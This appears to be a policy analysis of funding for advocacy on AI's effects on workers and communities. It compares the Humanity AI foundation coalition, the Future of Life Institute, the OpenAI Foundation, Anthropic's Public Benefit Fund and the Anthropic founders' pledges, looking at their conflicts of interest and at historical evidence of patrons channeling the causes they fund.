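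The charity also faces limits on its own lobbying. Most charities can choose the 501(h) election, which lets them spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A charity that spends $3 million a year may therefore spend $300,000 on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. Manifund's *Student organizing program for Humans in Control* describes a small group that works within these rules. Humans in Control, which organizes students around AI, uses the election to track its lobbying while it trains leaders and builds chapters. It measures success partly by how many representatives its members contact and persuade.

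The law permits much more than the first Humanity AI grants paid for, but it still restricts charities more than companies. Under the 501(h) test, a charity that spends $100 million a year can spend at most $1 million of that on lobbying, while an AI company has no such limit. Charities also can't spend money on elections to counter what companies spend.

Congress can also tighten the rules on foundations. In 1967 the Ford Foundation, now a member of Humanity AI, funded voter registration in Black neighborhoods of Cleveland shortly before the city elected Carl Stokes as its first Black mayor. Complaints about Ford's grants helped lead Congress to restrict foundations' political activity in 1969. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate dropped the idea. AI owners can't fire a foundation's trustees,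 but if their industry had enough allies in Congress, it could get foundations' work made more expensive or more of it forbidden.

### Where the fortunes came from

Five of the ten members got their money from older industries. Ford's came from cars, Doris Duke's from tobacco and electric power, Mellon's from banking and industry, and MacArthur's from insurance and real estate. Lumina began with money from the sale of a student loan business.

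The other five members are closer to the industry they want to influence. David Packard co-founded Hewlett-Packard, Mitch Kapor's company made the Lotus spreadsheet, and Pierre Omidyar founded eBay. David Siegel co-founded Two Sigma, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and most of its revenue has come from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Google also develops AI and could offer less at the next renewal, so Mozilla is the member most exposed to an AI developer's decision.

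Unlike Henry Ford, Omidyar, Kapor and Siegel are also still alive and could change their minds. None of this shows that a technology fortune makes a foundation timid. Omidyar Network co-chairs the coalition, and its chief executive, Michele Jawando, has been one of the bluntest critics of leaving AI's future to the companies. Humanity AI's first executive director, Beth Goldberg, spent eight years at Jigsaw, a Google incubator, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). She may be sympathetic to Google or may simply know well how it works, and the open call she announced in September suggests no reluctance to fund people who oppose AI companies.

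### What endowments gain from AI

What an endowment owns now may matter more than where the fortune came from. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI table*, two members, Ford and Omidyar Network, spent $5 million and $1.5 million on shares in the AI developer Anthropic in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, which isn't a founding member of Humanity AI, spent $1 million. The three foundations together bought just under 250,000 shares, less than 1% of the $884 million sale. Unchained reported that the biggest buyer, a firm aligned with Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, bought nearly $500 million worth.

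In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of Ford and Omidyar Network argued that buying Anthropic shares matched their missions because the company had committed to safety and public benefit. They also warned that companies displace workers who have no say in how employers use technology. These views are compatible, but the shares give the two foundations an interest in Anthropic selling more of the software that displaces people. Their stake is also so small that they could hardly expect much influence over the company.

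Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If Ford kept its shares and they are now worth thirty times what it paid, its $5 million investment has become $150 million, about three times the average member's five-year commitment to Humanity AI. That would still be less than 1% of Ford's endowment, so a fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't threaten Ford's other grants.

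Ordinary investments probably create a larger exposure. Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Flash Statistics Report* (2026) covers 115 foundations with $255 billion in long-term investments. The firm's *CY 2025 Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns* shows that, at the end of 2025, these foundations had on average about 66% of their portfolios in public shares, private equity and venture capital. These figures don't separate AI companies from others, but a foundation that buys a broad index of US shares owns a lot of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

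For example, suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 66% of it in shares, and a third of those shares, worth $2.2 billion, are in companies whose value depends heavily on AI. If those AI shares triple in value while everything else stays the same, the endowment grows to $14.4 billion and the minimum payout rises from $500 million to $720 million. In the kind of economy where this might happen, the union in the earlier example lost 44% of its dues. A foundation could therefore have more money to give just when unions have less, which is the best argument for having both as patrons.

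The same holdings also mean that a law that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would cost this foundation $220 million, almost half a year's grants. Trustees would rarely have to weigh such a loss directly against a grant, since the staff who choose grants usually don't manage the investments, and one grantee's campaign is unlikely to move the whole market. The holdings seem more likely to influence trustees slowly, by making the AI boom look like good news in every annual report.

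Concentrated holdings are more worrying. Charles Skorina's *Foundation Investing if you have seen one private foundation* (2025) reports that about 10% of foundations with over a billion dollars have portfolios concentrated in a single company, usually the source of the founder's wealth. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori held only Nvidia shares. It isn't part of Humanity AI, and it would be surprising if such a foundation funded a campaign to restrict the sale of AI chips. Concentration is also risky for grantees. The Packard Foundation held much of its money in Hewlett-Packard and a company spun off from it. When technology shares crashed after 2000, the foundation lost more than half its assets and had to cut its grants sharply. Advocates who rely on a foundation invested heavily in AI shares would do well in a boom but lose their funding in a crash.

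### A cryptocurrency gift and a campaigning funder

The Future of Life Institute is a much more combative funder than Humanity AI. Founded in 2014 to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, it both campaigns and makes grants. It organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. Politico reported in 2024 that the gift was worth about $665 million. That is more than the ten members of Humanity AI have promised in total.

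On paper, this is close to an ideal funding base. The money came from speculators in a dog-themed token, not from AI profits, and once the institute had sold the tokens, it didn't need a donor to renew its funding. The institute isn't completely separate from the industry, because one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. But it has less reason to fear a fall in AI shares than a foundation with an ordinary endowment, or than Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. However, nobody can plan to receive such a gift, and the institute's leaders are no more accountable to its beneficiaries than Ford's trustees are to theirs.

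The Future of Life Institute also funds people outside professional policy groups. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* set out a 2025 grant program that was open to anyone, with applicants initially submitting only three 200-word statements. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose slogan is "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the coalition in September. It plans to coordinate policy work at the state, federal and international levels and to develop messages that move people "from concern to action." These plans are closer to political campaigning than anything in Humanity AI's first round of grants.

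The institute, however, has mainly worried about humans losing control to AI systems. If governments banned superintelligent AI, the institute could claim a historic victory, but office workers could still lose their jobs to software that exists today. The two concerns overlap somewhat in practice. The institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, as did the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The American Federation of Teachers also endorsed it, although its academy receives money from AI companies. But when these groups disagree about what to demand first, those with their own funding will find it easier to press for their own priorities.

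### What patrons did to the civil rights movement

Humanity AI is too new for anyone to know whether its money will change what its grantees ask for. The best evidence on such channeling comes from the American civil rights movement, which relied partly on white donors and foundations. Three studies of the movement reach different conclusions, partly because they address different questions.

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared records of protest from the 1950s to 1980 with the foundation grants that the Black movement received. The money mostly came after the protest, which suggests that patrons didn't create the movement. It went largely to professional organizations and moderate groups instead of to those leading the protests. The grants probably helped turn the movement toward lawyers and paid staff, but Jenkins and Eckert didn't conclude that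 foundations had caused its decline. Protest was declining for other reasons, and the professional groups helped enforce the rights that protesters had won.

This design is good for showing what came first and which kinds of groups benefited, but it can't show what would have happened without the grants, because there was only one national movement and much else changed in the same years. Applied to AI, the study suggests that foundations are better at helping to secure gains than at starting the pressure that produces them. The first Humanity AI grants went to the same sort of professional organization, but they came before any mass movement of displaced workers, so there are few gains to secure yet.

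In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis (2019) used letters and other archival records to study one relationship in much more detail, that of the NAACP and the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, a young heir, had set up the fund in the 1920s with a fortune he didn't want. The NAACP had put much of its effort into fighting lynching and mob violence, but the fund's leaders were more interested in education and economic conditions. Francis argues that this was a case of "movement capture," in which the fund's money helped shift the NAACP toward a legal campaign over schooling. That campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

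Archives can show who proposed an idea and who resisted it, which a count of grants cannot. But a single case can't show how often such capture happens, and the NAACP might have turned to schools anyway. James Weldon Johnson, one of its leaders, sat on the Garland Fund's board, so patron and advocate were not fully separate. The case still gives reason to doubt that a sympathetic patron will be harmless. The Garland Fund was on the NAACP's side, and the campaign it favored won one of the most important legal victories of the century, but according to Francis, it also drew the organization away from fighting the racial violence that was killing Black Americans.

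The equivalent with AI would be hard to notice. Suppose office workers mostly want to keep their jobs or share in the profits, while a foundation prefers to fund work on biased algorithms. The workers' organization may win real protection against bias, and its staff may sincerely come to see that as the priority, even as the workers lose their jobs. Humanity AI's rule that affected people must set the goals is a sensible safeguard, but applicants know which three issues the fund has chosen and can shape their goals to match before they apply. It would be worth comparing what the open call's winners asked for before their grants with what they ask for three years later.

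Herbert Haines (1984) found a partly opposite effect. *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* tracked the outside income of seven major civil rights organizations from 1957 to 1970. As parts of the movement became more radical and riots spread in the later 1960s, donors gave more to the moderate groups, apparently because these now looked like the reasonable alternative. Haines calls this a positive radical flank effect. The radical groups didn't share in the increase, and donors largely abandoned the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee after it embraced Black Power.

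His data covered seven organizations over fourteen years, which was enough to show that the money rose when militancy did, but not that militancy was the only cause. Americans were also getting richer, and supporting civil rights had become respectable. Still, his finding matters for AI because it gives patrons a reason to pay that doesn't depend on generosity. Groups such as Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, could make a request for 90 days' notice of layoffs look modest. Even a foundation with plenty of AI shares might pay to help that request succeed, though it would be much less likely to fund Pause AI.

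## Funds controlled by AI developers: the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, have each set up a fund whose wealth is almost entirely the developer's own shares, whereas ordinary foundations usually hold most of their money in other things. On paper, the two funds together were worth roughly $200 billion in 2026, about 400 times what Humanity AI has promised over five years. If either fund decided to pay for organized representation, money would no longer be the main obstacle. But largely the same people run each fund and the company behind it, so someone who lost a job to the company's software would be asking them to pay for opposition to the company.

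### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In October 2025 it finished a restructuring that made the for-profit arm a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), the foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in January 2026, making the foundation the largest nonprofit in the United States. The stake's value rises and falls with that of the whole company, which these figures put at about $500 billion.

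The foundation also has formal authority over the company. An independent board with that authority could do more for displaced people than most grant programs, for example by stopping the company from selling software that fires people automatically. In January 2026, however, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A director on both boards who voted to fund a campaign against an OpenAI product would also be responsible for its sales.

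The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined OpenAI's boards. It also announced that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board. If Christiano sits only on that board, the overlap between the boards has shrunk slightly. His research has mostly been about how people can keep control of AI systems, so he may push the foundation to take the loss of that control seriously. None of the three comes from a union or a community organization.

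The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the 5% payout rule for private foundations. That rule would require it to pay out $6.5 billion a year on assets of $130 billion. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over a year, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), on curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, "AI resilience," and programs it hasn't announced. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, but OpenAI declined to give the Chronicle a timetable.

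A slow start is understandable because the foundation can't easily sell shares in a private company, and a billion dollars is more than a hundred times the $7.5 million that OpenAI gave away in 2024. Continued slowness would be harder to excuse once the foundation could sell its shares freely, but no law would require it to speed up.

### Grants to community groups

The People-First AI Fund is the part of the foundation's giving closest to representation. It began in September 2025 with $50 million. That December it chose 208 community organizations from nearly 3,000 applicants and gave them $40.5 million, an average of about $195,000 each. The recipients work on issues including civic engagement, AI literacy and job training, and they can spend the money on anything their charitable status allows. Unrestricted money suits organizing well, because organizers may spend months getting to know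 people before they have results to report.

The other $9.5 million went to six organizations. Five use AI in health care, and the sixth, the Lenfest Institute, will train local journalists to use AI responsibly. One of the health groups, Dollar For, helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven and hopes AI will help it erase $1 billion of medical debt. That would help the patients, but it wouldn't give them more say in how hospitals set their bills or use AI.

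The OpenAI Foundation added another $50 million for 2026. Its *Committing to communities* (2026) lists three kinds of work the foundation will fund: community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. Groups that help people with legal aid, public benefits or disability services get priority. Civic engagement and job training have no category of their own. Applicants must be charities, which excludes unions, and their budgets must generally be between $500,000 and $10 million. They must also show a "genuine interest" in how AI could strengthen their work, though they don't have to use OpenAI's products.

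That last condition probably matters most. A tenants' association could meet it by using AI to translate leaflets and then spend the grant on organizing tenants, but office workers who want to keep AI out of their department would struggle to meet it. Humanity AI's open call is nearly the opposite, because it invites worker organizing.

### Eyes on OpenAI

When OpenAI considered ending nonprofit control, a group of nonprofits, civil rights organizations, labor advocates and foundations formed a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI. The coalition, which now has more than 60 members, argues that OpenAI built its value as a charity, so that value belongs to the public and people independent of the company should govern it. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, asked whether OpenAI had created a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk," referring to OpenAI's chief executive.

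Some critics mainly want the OpenAI Foundation to give more money. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called its first grants embarrassingly small for an organization of its size. But Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which has a grant from Humanity AI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation is a "glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion. OpenAI could only meet her objection by giving up control of the foundation.

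OpenAI has answered the first kind of criticism more readily than the second. In 2025 it convened an advisory commission of nonprofit leaders, including the labor organizer Dolores Huerta. The commission recommended both the $50 million community fund and a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its business. OpenAI created the fund but left the two boards nearly identical. The commission had no power to bind OpenAI and disbanded after its report. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions when they approved the restructuring, and they have continuing authority over the charity, but the coalition can't make them use it.

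OpenAI has also subpoenaed several nonprofits that criticized it, some of them coalition members, demanding internal communications about their organizing and funding. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and sued it over the restructuring, seeking $134 billion. OpenAI was looking for links between the nonprofits and Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in October 2025 that the timing of the groups' opposition, after Musk had sued, raised fair questions about who was paying for it.

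This reason is not absurd, since the public would want to know if a rival billionaire were secretly paying for a grassroots campaign. But whatever OpenAI's motive, a small nonprofit has to hire a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and other groups will notice that criticizing the company can lead to legal bills. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's commission, called the subpoenas "distressing." The separation between the company's lawyers and the foundation's grant staff offers grantees little reassurance, because nearly the same directors oversee both.

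PICO California's experience is more reassuring. PICO is a network of religious and community groups that organize local people, and it belongs to Eyes on OpenAI. The foundation knew PICO was a critic when it gave the network $450,000, more than twice the average grant. PICO's director said that the application was fairly light and that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity. PICO has stayed in the coalition and still publicly presses the foundation to give more, though more grants would cost OpenAI's business nothing. Nobody knows yet whether the foundation would renew the grant of an organization that had helped pass a law against one of OpenAI's products.

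### What nonprofits tell regulators after a grant

Evidence from other industries suggests that PICO may not be typical. Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft and invite comments. Officials expect a company's comment to be self-serving, so they may pay more attention when a charity makes the same point. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand et al., 2021) examined whether donations influence what charities tell these agencies. It matched grants from large companies' foundations with comments on federal regulations from 2003 to 2016 and measured how similar the comments were.

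Shortly after receiving money from a company, nonprofits became more likely to comment on the same regulations as that company. Recent grantees' comments were also more similar to the donor's comment than other nonprofits' comments on the same regulation were. When a company's grantees had also commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule resembled the company's comment more closely.

Companies may give to groups that already agree with them, but long-standing agreement wouldn't by itself produce more shared comments just after a grant. Prior agreement could still be part of the explanation, because a company could give money to a friendly group when a relevant regulation is coming, or the grant could pay for staff time to express a view the group already held. The finding about agencies is the hardest to interpret, because the nonprofit and the agency might independently find the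 same good argument convincing.

However, channeling can distort the debate even when the company doesn't pressure advocates or change anyone's mind. Suppose ten charities have opinions about a rule on AI in hiring, five on each side, but none can spare the staff to write a comment. If an AI company funds the five that agree with it, the agency will hear only from that side, even though every comment is sincere.

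The People-First AI Fund would be a good place to look for the same effect. Researchers could compare the groups that narrowly won grants with those that narrowly missed, and track how often each commented on AI rules over several years, and on which side. They would need OpenAI to release its scores for the nearly 3,000 applications. One outspoken grantee like PICO doesn't rule out an average shift among the other 207.

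### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a fund in October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public. Unlike OpenAI, it had never been a nonprofit, so it had no charitable assets to preserve and the gift was voluntary. The fund is separate from the shares that Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged to charity and from the company's match for employees. Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, according to its share-offering filing, as cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares were worth about $74 billion on November 23.

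The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form over a charity so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. This flexibility could help representation, because such a company could support advocacy groups that aren't charities and, within the limits of labor law, some unions. Humanity AI's open call can only give grants to charities.

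But organizing the fund as a limited liability company also makes the promise easier to undo. A charity's assets have to stay in charitable use, and a state attorney general can sue to keep them there. The owner of a limited liability company can generally rewrite its purposes unless the owner has bound itself in some other way. Charities also have to publish a yearly return listing their grants, while a limited liability company does not. Neither Anthropic's fund nor the OpenAI Foundation has a minimum payout, but the OpenAI Foundation, despite the criticism of it, has stronger legal protection for keeping its assets in charitable use.

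Anthropic hadn't said by late November who would run the fund. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, reported that the company would disclose the fund's governance in the coming months. Anthropic's board decides whether the fund gets more shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elect a majority of the directors and have no financial stake in the company. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

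Trustees who own no shares are a safeguard, because they don't lose money when Anthropic gives more away. But they don't represent the public; the filing describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the fund's own shares carry no vote. A fund with 5% of Anthropic therefore has no say in the company's decisions.

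For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares to the stake. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the offering price of $83, which would put the first increase at about $124.50. At that price the existing stake would be worth $105 billion and the extra 2% about $42 billion. The design is sensible because the public's portion would rise in the same years that AI might be displacing the most people. But the board can decline to add the shares, and adding them would slightly reduce every other shareholder's portion of the company.

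Anthropic plans to publish a report on its public benefit. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report on this to its stockholders at least every two years. Only stockholders with a large enough holding, not displaced workers, can sue if they think the directors have ignored the public benefit. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes experts who said the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. Stock market rules concern what matters to investors, so they don't require a company worth $1.5 trillion to disclose a $500,000 grant or a decision not to renew one.

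The $200 million commitment for studying AI's effect on workers came from Anthropic, not its Public Benefit Fund. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, reported it in June, four months before the fund existed, and Anthropic describes it as a promise the company had already made. Some reports have credited it to the fund, including UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch article and calls it the fund's first commitment. The fund doesn't seem to have made any grants by late November, and it had no timetable for making them.

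Anthropic has said that none of the shares in the fund will pay for lobbying or political donations, which limits what the fund can do for representation. This should reassure anyone who feared that the $74 billion would be used for political influence. It also means the fund can't pay for a campaign to get Congress to pass a law on AI layoffs, while Anthropic can still lobby with its other money. The fund could still pay for organizing and other work that the tax rules for charities don't count as lobbying, but it is unclear whether Anthropic will define lobbying as narrowly as those rules do.

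### Giving that depends on one share price

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later. The fund lost $8 billion in value, 16 times the total Humanity AI has promised. The drop did no harm because the fund wasn't paying anyone yet, but an advocacy group can't plan its payroll around income that fluctuates this much. A fund could smooth its grants by selling shares in good years and keeping the cash.

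OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, presents the foundation's link to the company as an advantage because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the foundation can give. He has a point, since unions might be losing dues in the same years. But this works only if OpenAI is the company that succeeds. If a cheaper competitor's software replaces the workers, they lose their jobs and the foundation loses its money too. Members of Eyes on OpenAI want the foundation to diversify because its assets could shrink badly if AI valuations fall.

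Diversifying would also reduce the OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest. Suppose a $1 million grant to an advocacy group makes a law one percentage point more likely to pass, and the law would cut the value of AI companies by 10%. The hypothetical foundation described earlier, with $2.2 billion of its $10 billion in AI shares, would lose $220 million if the law passed. Its expected loss from making the grant is $2.2 million. The OpenAI Foundation would lose $13 billion, so its expected loss is $130 million, or 130 times the grant. Its directors could still approve the grant on principle, but they would have to explain why they had spent a charity's money on reducing its assets, and a cautious lawyer might advise against the grant.

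### California's insurers and Novo Nordisk

California has dealt with a similar problem before. In the 1990s, the state let several nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies, but only after their charitable assets had gone permanently to the public good. Blue Cross of California's conversion in 1996 created the California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation, with more than $3 billion between them. Much of this was at first stock in the new company, which the foundations were to sell over time. Another conversion created the California Wellness Foundation. Each foundation has a board separate from the insurer's.

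Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation concludes from those cases that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public and that independent people should govern them. OpenAI's restructuring kept the assets in a charity but fell short of the second principle, because it left the same people in control of them. Anthropic's fund didn't come from converting a nonprofit, so the first principle doesn't apply, but independent governance is still good advice for any company that wants people to trust its fund.

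Independence affected what the money paid for. In 2010 the California Endowment began a ten-year, $1 billion program in 14 communities that supported, among other things, residents and young people organizing to change local policy. An insurer might have paid for clinics and health fairs in the same places, but it is hard to imagine one funding people to organize over who gets health coverage and on what terms.

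However, the conversion foundations gave up any lasting say over the insurers. Doing the same at OpenAI would leave investors in control of the company, and many people who worry about humans losing out to AI systems want a nonprofit to be able to overrule those investors. To keep the two jobs on separate boards, OpenAI could keep a nonprofit with voting control and move most of the shares' economic value to a second foundation, with no directors in common, that would sell the shares gradually.

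The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark shows that a foundation can control a company and still pursue its own work. It controls the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy and spends its income on scientific research and health. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation makes large, predictable grants each year and has a fully independent board. This slightly overstates the board's independence. In late 2025 the foundation pushed out much of the company's board after a disagreement, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became the company's chair as well.

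Even so, the Novo Nordisk Foundation clearly controls the company. It also has a large portfolio of other investments, which mattered when Novo Nordisk's shares fell by more than half from their 2024 peak. It is a better model than OpenAI's for steady giving. It is less promising as a model for funding representation, because the medical research it funds rarely threatens a drug company, and it is not expected to pay for campaigns against high drug prices.

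### How much pays for representation

Neither developer reports its funding for representation separately from other work, so the table gives a rough idea by sorting the charitable commitments whose amount and purpose are known. It leaves out the OpenAI Foundation's broader pledges for health and AI resilience, and the developers' money for the teachers' academy.

| Commitment | Amount | Main use |
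|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, December 2025 | $40.5 million | Unrestricted support for 208 community groups, some of which organize |
| People-First AI Fund, second wave | $9.5 million | AI in health care, training for journalists |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | Local services, arts and journalism, with an interest in AI |
| OpenAI research grants | $2 million | Studies of harm from AI |
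| Anthropic's labor market commitment | $200 million | Research on AI and work, then help for displaced workers |
| Anthropic's Claude Corps | $150 million | Fellows who help nonprofits use AI |
| Anthropic's fund at the San Francisco Foundation | $50 million | Bay Area nonprofits, beginning with a food bank and shelters |

The total is $502 million, almost exactly what Humanity AI's ten foundations have promised. PICO's $450,000 is less than a thousandth of it. Other groups among the first 208 surely organize too, but even if a quarter of the $40.5 million for those 208 groups pays for organizing and campaigning, that is about 2% of the total. Some of the 2026 grants and the San Francisco money may add to this. None of the $502 million comes from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, so the table is better evidence of the two companies' giving habits than of what that fund will do.

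Far more money goes to helping nonprofits use AI. Claude Corps, for instance, will place 1,000 fellows trained to use Anthropic's chatbot at a wide range of organizations for a year. At least 400 hosts will each get a $10,000 grant and free credits for the chatbot, so the cash grants will come to at least $4 million of the $150 million. Overstretched charities may be very glad of the help, as one that Gamboa spoke to was, but they may also become customers. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, objected that AI companies can't be responsible for defining their own altruistic mandate and said the public has to do it.

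Competition between developers could help critics a little. The San Francisco Foundation, which received one of OpenAI's subpoenas, now holds $50 million from OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. The foundation can't spend the money freely, because it is in a donor-advised fund, where the donor recommends which charities get the grants. A group that criticizes only one of the two companies might still get funding from the other, but a group that wants limits on both would be asking an opponent for money either way.

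Anthropic could pay for representation without controlling it, because the Public Benefit Fund's structure would allow shares to be given away outright. One percent of the fund, worth about $740 million in November, could endow an independent foundation whose trustees were chosen by worker and community organizations. After selling the shares and diversifying, the foundation could pay out 5%, or $37 million, a year. That is more than four times Humanity AI's first round of pooled grants, and the foundation would not depend on Anthropic to renew its funding.

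## Personal fortunes made in AI: the pledges of Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund belongs to the company, but the seven founders own about twice as many shares as the fund does and can give theirs to anyone. Employees can do the same with their shares once the restrictions on sales and gifts end. Neither founders nor employees need a board's permission to support a group that wants to restrain AI companies, but their fortunes would shrink if the group succeeded.

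### The founders' promise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that he and his six co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve the problem. He had also predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei, himself an AI owner, has described the danger of people losing out to AI owners more bluntly than most patrons have.

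Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' shareholdings from the prospectus, which add up to 1.7 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, 80% of that is worth about $113 billion, close to the Associated Press's estimate of $112 billion. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) gives a closing price of $91.88 on November 27, which made the 80% worth $125 billion. If the founders put $112 billion into private foundations, the 5% payout rule would require grants of around $5.6 billion a year, or 56 times what Humanity AI's members promised per year. Each founder would still have about $4 billion.

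Nobody can enforce these pledges, however. Anthropic's share-offering filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Canelakes notes that the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Other rich people's promises have a mixed record. Fore cites critics who complain that most signers of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their money, haven't followed through. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

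There is some reason to expect better from this group. In 2010, when he was a student with no fortune and little publicity to gain, Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of his income for life. Two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, also signed it, and Infobae cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 50 signers among Anthropic's current and former staff. Giving away 10% of a salary is much easier than giving away $16 billion, but they seem to have been in the habit of giving before they became wealthy.

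The pledge would spread the wealth Amodei worries about, but it would do less about power. The founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single special share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains that a majority of the seven directors decides how that share votes, so four people can decide it. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a founder keeps a say in that decision by keeping just 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the offering. The founders could therefore give away 98% of their stock without losing any of these votes.

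### Employees' shares and the company match

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are in a program in which the company matches the shares they donate. Longer-serving employees get three matching shares for each share they give. Those with offer letters dated May 17, 2024 or later get one, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that, at $95 a share, employees' pledges are worth about $23 billion and Anthropic would add around $53 billion in matching shares.

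These gifts are more certain than the founders' promise because employees already donated some shares in August 2026. In October, Anthropic matched them with about 28 million non-voting shares, which it valued at $2 billion. The match gives early employees more influence over where charity money goes. If someone who joined in 2022 donates one share, charities can receive four including the match, compared with two for a recent hire.

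Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports. The figures above add up to about 18%, with about 8% of the company from the founders' pledge, 5% from the Public Benefit Fund, and nearly 5% from employees' pledges and the match. But the founders can withdraw their pledge, which is almost half of the total.

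Little of this money is available yet, so an advocacy group that needs to pay an organizer this winter can't count on any of it. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must schedule their sales in advance, and many have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. For most holders, the restrictions last up to 180 days from the offering, until mid-May 2027. The founders may have to wait a full year to sell some of their shares, though they could sell sooner if the timing of the company's results is favorable.

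### How a share becomes a grant

If an employee who joined in 2022 chooses to donate 10,000 shares when the price is $90, the gift is worth $900,000. Under matching terms that Anthropic set, the company adds 30,000 shares worth $2.7 million, for a total of $3.6 million.

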